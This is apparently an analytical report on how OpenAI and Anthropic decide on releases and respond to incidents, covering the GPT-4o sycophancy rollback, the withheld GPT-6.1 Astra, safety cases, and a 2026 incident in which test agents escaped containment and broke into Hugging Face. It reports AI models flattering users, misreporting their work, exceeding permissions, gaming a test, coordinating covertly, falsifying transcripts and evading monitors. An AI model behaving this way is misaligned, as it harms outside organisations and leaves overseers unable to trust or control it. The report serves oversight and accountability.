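- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each model informally before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between the numbers and the testers' subjective impressions. It chose the numbers and finished the release on 25 April. The model praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

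The user trial provided almost no evidence on this point. Flattery scores well in a trial that measures whether people like a model, so a favourable result was to be expected even if the testers were right. OpenAI had treated the result as an independent reason to doubt them. Boisjoly was at a similar disadvantage before the Challenger launch because he couldn't put a number on his worry about the cold.

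Nobody outside OpenAI knows who made the decision, and the company's two posts refer only to "we". In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times identified the doubters as members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and reported that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI didn't disclose in its posts how many testers objected, exactly what they said, or the seniority of the person who heard them.

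The Safety Advisory Group probably had no part in it. The framework covers updates that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, and making GPT-4o more flattering would not do that. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked risks, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and would be handled through rules for model behaviour and monitoring for misuse. That was a defensible way to keep the framework focused on catastrophes, but it meant that a change affecting hundreds of millions of people got a much weaker review than a new model's biology skills would.

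Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to require explicit approval of each model's behaviour before release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version. This decision gave the company a chance to keep the promise it had made 17 months earlier.

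In *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain told CBS News that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes more detail from the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It would also go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

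The new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did improve in one way. It was less prone than earlier models to what Jain called laziness, giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described this as a trade-off. Persistence is useful when the obstacle is a bug but dangerous when it is a security rule, and training a model not to give up on bugs may also make it less likely to stop at security rules.

Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and they had measurements, whereas the testers in April 2025 had only their impressions. OpenAI had published a new set of alignment tests with GPT-6 Astra, so it could compare the new version with a model already on the market. Commercial pressure was also lower, since customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and the company planned to train new versions from the same base model. Altman said on CNBC that the decision was a normal part of business,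 because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was unsafe and very profitable.

OpenAI's public statements leave out most of what an outsider would need to assess the decision. Jain explained it, but neither Jain nor Altman said who made it. The company didn't disclose the scores, the threshold they had to meet, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the board's committee took part. It also didn't say whether staff could keep using the model internally, where its tendency to exceed its permissions might do more damage than it would among customers.

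The missing bar became more of a problem when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the safety documentation, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is similar to, if not the same as, one of the two failings that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026).

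There are innocent explanations. GPT-6.2 may omit obstacles far less often than GPT-6.1 did, or OpenAI may have stopped GPT-6.1 mainly because the model exceeded its authority. But two months of delay may also have made the company more tolerant. Without comparable scores for all three models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right. A published standard for release would settle the question and protect the company from the suspicion that it became more lenient because of the delay.

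Neither decision depended on a capability threshold, the part of OpenAI's rules that has received the most attention. The GPT-4o update was far below any threshold. The Astra line had already reached Critical in September, and OpenAI had released it with extra safeguards. The framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any High or Critical model, so the advisory group may well have discussed GPT-6.1's behaviour, but OpenAI has given no public account of any such discussion.

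### Safety cases

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning in 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI still relied on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. He argued that advanced AI needed protections more like those of nuclear power and aviation. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* also includes the company's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

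A few days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI had taken up one of the tools those industries use, the safety case. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation, which OpenAI hopes will eventually amount to a safety case.

A safety case requires whoever creates a risk to explain why it is acceptable, instead of ticking off a regulator's list. Britain developed the idea for nuclear power. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, it began to license nuclear sites, and operators had to satisfy an inspectorate that their plants were safe. It extended the approach to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The British armed forces adopted safety cases for their aircraft, and air traffic services in Europe use them too. Civil airliners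 are mostly certified against detailed rules, as the 737 MAX was.

The explanation has three parts. The top claim might be that staff can safely use Heron to write code for three months. The argument might be that Heron can't reach the training system, and that monitors would catch it if it tried. The evidence would include the results of attempts to break out and the share of planted attacks that the monitors caught. A reader can then see which claim each piece of evidence supports, and what would follow if that evidence were wrong.

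#### The objection from Nimrod

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire.

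Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left around 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but presented the work to its customer as finished without disclosing how much remained. An independent adviser still signed off the work.

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT, thinks the method is partly at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have them look for ways the system could become dangerous instead. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

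Her objection is serious for a company that has already set a launch date. Heron's chief executive could privately decide to release the model before staff wrote the safety case, and they could still write an excellent one without any reader being able to tell that the decision came first. The temptation to decide first would also exist in training, because OpenAI's proposal applies before a run *continues*, when the company may already have spent a great deal on it.

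Defenders of safety cases have several answers. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start from the danger. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed a widely used notation for these arguments, had already described the "apologetic" safety case in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). Such a case makes excuses for a design nobody is willing to change, and Kelly regarded it as a misuse of the method. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that authors search for "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each. Defenders can also say that companies reason backwards from decisions with or without safety cases, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to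 attack.

That last point is persuasive only if the critic has some power. A British nuclear inspector can refuse permission to operate, whereas OpenAI would both write and approve its own cases. Its guidelines do include written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff suppose that a run has gone wrong and explain how. This is close to what Leveson wants. According to thezvi, the guidelines also name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the people who approve training. If all three must agree, the head of safety could veto training, a power the Safety Advisory Group has never had over a release. thezvi would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that the vetoes don't all belong to one level of management.

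#### What is harder for AI

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star." It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make for a model's safety: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted to behave well, or a credible AI adviser judges it to be safe. OpenAI relied for years on inability, the simplest of the four, but can no longer make that argument about cyberattacks now that Astra has crossed the Critical threshold.

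The argument from control depends largely on monitors that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to attempt sabotage without alerting the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests. The argument from trust depends on good behaviour in evaluations, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. A developer could use an AI adviser, but would then need a safety case for the adviser.

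These results come from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than the model before it. Several imperfect arguments can still make a fairly strong case if they fail for different reasons. An engineer can usually assume this of physical faults, such as a cracked pipe and a faulty gauge. Arguments about a model may fail for the same reason, because a model that recognises tests and can hide its reasoning would undermine both the evidence that it can be controlled and the evidence that it can be trusted.

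AI developers also have much less time to write a safety case than nuclear operators do. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so its operator can spend years on the case and revise it as it gains experience. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready to assess within four weeks. If Heron's developers took three months to write a thorough case, their staff might move on to the next model before it was finished.

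## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: signs seen in May and understood in July

A safety case goes out of date when staff learn something that the people who wrote it never hear about. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed one of the company's agents (models that use software tools to work through a task) exchanging messages with other agents, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI did not understand what this meant until July.

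By then, hundreds of agents taking a cybersecurity test had left their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

Most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes in detail what the agents did. But OpenAI limited the study to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the company's own investigation was outside the study's scope, so the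 researchers could not check when staff and executives learned of the problem.

### Who knew what, and when

The dates below are OpenAI's. The third column is an interpretation, and the last lists what the company's two accounts leave open.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Missing link | Gap in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages on a shared internal service | Monitoring | Whether any monitor covered this training run |
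| About 26 May | A team sees the messages and the forbidden internet access | A rule for passing the signal up | Which team it was, whom it told and what they answered |
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to the agents' messages, and they advise that the test can continue | A trigger for stopping | Who accepted the advice, and whether the staff knew about May |
| 5–7 July | Security staff repair the service after a crash, and tests restart | Someone to join the signals | Who approved the restart |
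| 8–13 July | Agents create a new message board and break into Hugging Face | Monitoring | Whether any alert reached staff in these six days |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, and OpenAI asks whether its own data is safe | Someone to join the signals | Whether anyone at OpenAI suspected its agents |
| 19 July | An alert starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests more than five hours later | A trigger for stopping | Who gave the order to stop |
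| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents, tells Hugging Face and then tells the public | None | When the chief executive and the board first heard |

### Three chances before the break-in

The team that saw the agents' messages in May might not have found them remarkable. Models often find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI had patched most of the cases it noticed. An agent that got around a restriction could look like one more bug. NASA's engineers similarly came to see damaged O-rings as unremarkable.

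May was still probably the best time to act, because the agents were in training. Training had rewarded some of the rule-breaking, and OpenAI later found that agents shared data without permission much more often as one training run went on. The agents that built the new message board in July had trained while the old one was open. By letting training continue, OpenAI left a security hole open and probably also strengthened the model's habit of breaking rules.

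Agents in an unrelated training run also used other people's Hugging Face accounts in late May. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July break-in. But if staff had recognised it at the time, they could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks earlier.

The second chance, on 27 June, is harder to explain. A security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced it to the right test and discovered that agents were using the shared service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI hasn't explained why. Perhaps suspicious network traffic seemed normal for a test of hacking skills.

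These staff knew about the message board eight days before a crash forced OpenAI to repair the service. Yet OpenAI's technical report states that the leaders handling the repair didn't know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. The company's shorter account mentions the team that noticed the problem in May but leaves out the June alert. That omission matters because the alert had reached people whose job was to respond. They might not have needed to understand the agents' aims if a rule had required them to suspend any test whose agents exceeded their permissions. The critical-information list for Heron has a trigger of this kind.

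The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, security staff found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told its supplier about the flaw. All of this was good security practice. The rebuild also unintentionally erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day or so agents had regained internet access and made a new board.

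By then, several groups each had part of the explanation. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, the on-call staff had connected similar messages to the cybersecurity test, and the security staff knew how far the agents had got into the service. The test's records also showed that 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Agents that rarely gave up were therefore working on tasks they couldn't complete honestly. These 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board.

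Such facts are easier to connect after an accident, and a large laboratory presumably sees many odd results that lead nowhere. OpenAI's two accounts differ on how much blame it accepts. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", the wording quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), while its shorter account says that they "should have". "Should have" seems fairer for 27 June, when staff had already found the board.

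### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any OpenAI data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates it to 16 July.

OpenAI found the answer after agents attacked its own research systems. A security alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

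On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies realised only then that they might be investigating the same attack. With the server's name, Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself within days.

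Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. They write that engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until a July audit. OpenAI's August accounts mention no audit by that name, but the term probably refers to the investigation that began on 19 July. Responders disabled 311 folders that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Researchers later searched millions of past training and test runs and found that the rule-breaking had been increasing during training.

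OpenAI's executives received regular reports once teams had worked out the scope of the activity. This suggests they learned of it on or soon after 19 July, but OpenAI gives no date. It hasn't disclosed when the board's Safety and Security Committee first heard about it, or whether the Safety Advisory Group knew anything in May or June. The company says it is still reviewing the processes that shaped its response.

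### Whether better reporting would have been enough

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats the incident first as a failure of basic cybersecurity. The panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel's graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

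Better reporting would mainly help with monitoring and response, and only as long as agents leave signs that people can read. There is already some reason to doubt they always will. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but investigators of the next incident will need to know which records agents can alter.

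In this case the signs were not hard to read. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the July board, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had automated monitors that could read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest, including its staff's use of models for coding and many of its largest training runs.

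OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, and the monitors may do worse on a new one. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work, so a research team short of computing power has a reason to ask for an exemption.

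### Two pauses in training

Immediately after the discovery, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. Finding every copy of the responsible models took longer. By 23 July, teams had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version. A person with the authority to stop a model also needs an accurate list of where it is running.

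The two-week training pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August covered the latest models it meant to release. It was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. It also cited Astra's possible Critical rating, a finding it reached only on 7 August. If the two weeks were over when OpenAI announced the pause, the pause began before 7 August. That would make the Hugging Face incident the likelier cause, though staff may already have seen early results for Astra.

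OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify the person who ordered the pause, but it is somewhat clearer about the conditions for resuming work. Each project needed stronger isolation from other systems and tighter limits on internet access, and training with tools needed monitoring. Safety research was to move to the new environments first.

The largest planned run was still on hold. Before starting it, staff had to check how the models behaved in smaller-scale training, confirm that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

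The company's plans suggest that these powers were unclear in July. In August it was still working out who could pause or end a misbehaving job, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. It was also writing triggers based on how serious a behaviour is. One will cover unauthorised coordination between agents, which the team had noticed in May.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report tied it to a separate escape on 20 September, during which the company's kill switch failed.

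It is also unclear who ordered this pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, states that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. It is unclear whether these measures were conditions for restarting.

### What a 35-second halt can do

In August, OpenAI was still developing a company-wide tool for halting tests. The failed switch in September shows why Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to test their stop authorities. By November, OpenAI had the central control that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

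The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. In the Hugging Face case, about 54 days passed between the first observation in May and the alert on 19 July, and another five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests. A faster switch would have shortened only the stopping itself. The August rule that gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm would have saved more time. If it had existed and covered the July alert, the pause would have been due at about 12:35, roughly two hours before agents began reading the stored secrets. OpenAI is also working on a system that will end a test automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond.

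After stopping a model's output, staff still have to find and remove what the model has left behind before they can safely restart anything. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

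The state argues that OpenAI violated California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance. Unlike the shareholders' suits against Boeing and Blue Bell, the state brings these claims on behalf of the public, and they concern risks to outsiders.

OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The claim that OpenAI is being singled out has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins during their own tests, but a problem common in the industry is also easier to foresee.

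What the team saw in May will probably be important evidence, because the state accuses OpenAI of *knowingly* developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The court may have to decide whether the company knew something that one team had noticed but its incident leaders had not understood.

Bonta has also mentioned 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), these are cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be at most $400,000. The state's other requests could cost OpenAI far more. It wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make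 the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

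Four incidents among 141,000 transcripts would be about one in 35,000. Someone reading 100 transcripts a day would find one about once a year, so Anthropic could hardly have relied on staff noticing them by chance. OpenAI's problem in June was different, because people had found the agents' messages and let the test continue. A better rule for reporting concerns would have helped OpenAI, but it would not have helped Anthropic until someone searched the transcripts.

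It isn't clear whether Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident or whether the company learned of it another way. Either way, the original count of three was too low. An executive who receives a count like this should ask how many incidents the search may have missed. Staff can estimate that by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Anthropic began its search because a competitor had disclosed an attack. It could instead run such searches on a fixed schedule, with a deadline for reporting the results to whoever can suspend testing. Searching soon after each batch of tests would also warn affected organisations earlier.

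## Anthropic: approval by executives, and when the board and trust must agree

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy, decide whether its models are safe enough to develop and use. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on what its competitors are doing.

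These rules come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Until February 2026, the policy also implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. The company dropped that commitment because its competitors had not made the same one.

### From draft to approval

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every model the company has released and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It describes what could go wrong, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the risk that remains, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk.

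| Who | Part in the Risk Report |
|---|---|
| Internal experts | Assess the risks and write the draft |
| Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | Look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the report, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release may follow |
| Board and trust | Receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback soon after approval |
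| At least 200 employees | Receive the final report without redactions |

The internal feedback is a useful addition because criticism of the draft should reach the directors and trustees even if the executives rejected it. At NASA, the objections of Thiokol's engineers reached only the booster managers. Anthropic's staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets a summary of these reports every quarter, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one director.

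But the directors and trustees receive all this after the executives have decided. Risk Reports also come out on a schedule, so many decisions fall between two reports. If staff are already using an internal model that Anthropic judges to be significantly riskier than earlier ones, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis of it. The next Risk Report must then review whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. That review may improve later decisions, but staff can use the model before it takes place.

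The trust had little information beyond the executives' reports until version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), that version entitled the trust to regular briefings, let it request an outside review of a Risk Report, and required its approval for Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The trust can't use a review to block a release, because the policy gives it no veto over ordinary decisions. In a full outside review, reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, but does not yet require it.

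### When competitors enter the calculation

Marginal risk, the part a developer adds to the existing danger, depends on how many similar models are already available. Suppose four companies, including Heron's, have similar models that could help a terrorist group build a biological weapon. A group that can't use Heron will probably use another model, so each release adds less danger than the one before. The figures here are invented:

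| Models released | Chance of a catastrophe within a year | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.3 points |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.2 points |

If Heron comes fourth, its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Its absolute risk, meaning the risk it would create as the only model available, is 1 point. A company willing to accept up to 0.5 points would release Heron if it used marginal risk and hold it back if it used absolute risk.

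Every competitor can make the same calculation, because each can treat its own model as the fourth. The four marginal risks add up to 0.8 points, but the total risk to the world is 2 points, so the calculations leave out more than half of it.

Anthropic's policy therefore adds requirements when the company relies on such an argument. If the executives find that the industry's models pose a high absolute risk and go ahead partly on marginal grounds, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision and what Anthropic did to warn the public and seek regulation. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

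Requiring more approvals here is sensible, but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role was major. Questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who would otherwise decide without the board and trust. The executives can also avoid the question by finding that absolute risk is low, because then they don't need a marginal argument. An overoptimistic assessment could therefore lead to a worse decision and also keep that decision from the board and trust.

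Anthropic handles redactions better. If the public version of a report on its most capable models leaves out too much for a reader to judge the risk, the company must get an outside review of the report. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that too much has been left out, so none of them can block the review alone. The company could apply the same rule to marginal risk.

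### Why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy linked capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this commitment was never unconditional. A footnote in later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

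Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. One company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone, since RAND says its highest level of security is "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

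Anthropic's main argument is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

In the example of the four companies, a pause by Heron's developer would lower the danger from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. But suppose the developer needs a frontier model for its safety research, and its rivals use that research to prevent attacks. If losing the research raised the danger posed by the other three models from 1.8 to 2.1 percent, pausing would make the world slightly less safe. The argument is valid, but nobody has measured that increase of 0.3 percentage points, and the company has a commercial interest in believing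 in it.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have warned governments more clearly than a published report of high risk will. They came to view the policy more favourably because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment it would not keep. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could be very expensive. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as requiring the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

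thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, calling the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and complaining that people had made important decisions in reliance on the old promises. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it dropped it, though the author doesn't claim that one caused the other.

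Anthropic's account of the old policy partly supports the critics. The company says the policy pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that the burden was reasonable. So the commitment worked at the one threshold where it had required major new safeguards, and Anthropic removed it before reaching a harder one. The safety goals that replaced it are public, and Anthropic grades its own progress, but missing a goal doesn't stop a release.

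Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors can make strong safety arguments that it can't yet match. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. The first condition will rarely be met, because Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart.

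### Claude Opus 4: safeguards in case of doubt

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. Evaluators had found that it might help novices make biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Kaplan told TIME that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible.

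Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous. Since October 2024, its policy had asked staff to show that a new model was far enough below a threshold, and if they couldn't, the stronger safeguards applied. Thiokol's engineers had faced the opposite burden of showing that a launch was unsafe. The safeguards for Opus 4 included automated filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and better protection of the weights against theft.

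The precaution cost Anthropic fairly little, since it could still sell the model. Eight days before the release, the company had also changed the standard so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, while many more people might get past its filters. That is plausible, but the timing invites suspicion that Anthropic changed the standard to fit the model.

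Obsolete reported another discrepancy. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, including tests to give early warning of that level. When it released Opus 4, it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those tests. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main list of revisions.

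### Claude Mythos: a restriction the policy did not require

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected organisations rather than the public, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

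Anthropic had every right to restrict Mythos, but its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. Earlier versions of the policy had listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing, but Williams and Freund noticed that version 3 no longer mentioned them. Without a threshold, outsiders could not tell what evidence would have justified a wider release or whose agreement it would have needed.

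Amodei has since cited the delay of Mythos as evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that such decisions were expensive but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. According to the model's system card, where Anthropic reports its test results, the company had already spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, its first such review before an internal deployment. One day is long enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but not one that misbehaves rarely or only during long tasks.

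Internal review is now a regular part of Anthropic's process, and the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. By November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic waited 14 days before using any newly trained model that advanced the frontier in research on future models, with an exception for safety work. The wait applies to the internal use most likely to pass a fault on to the next model.

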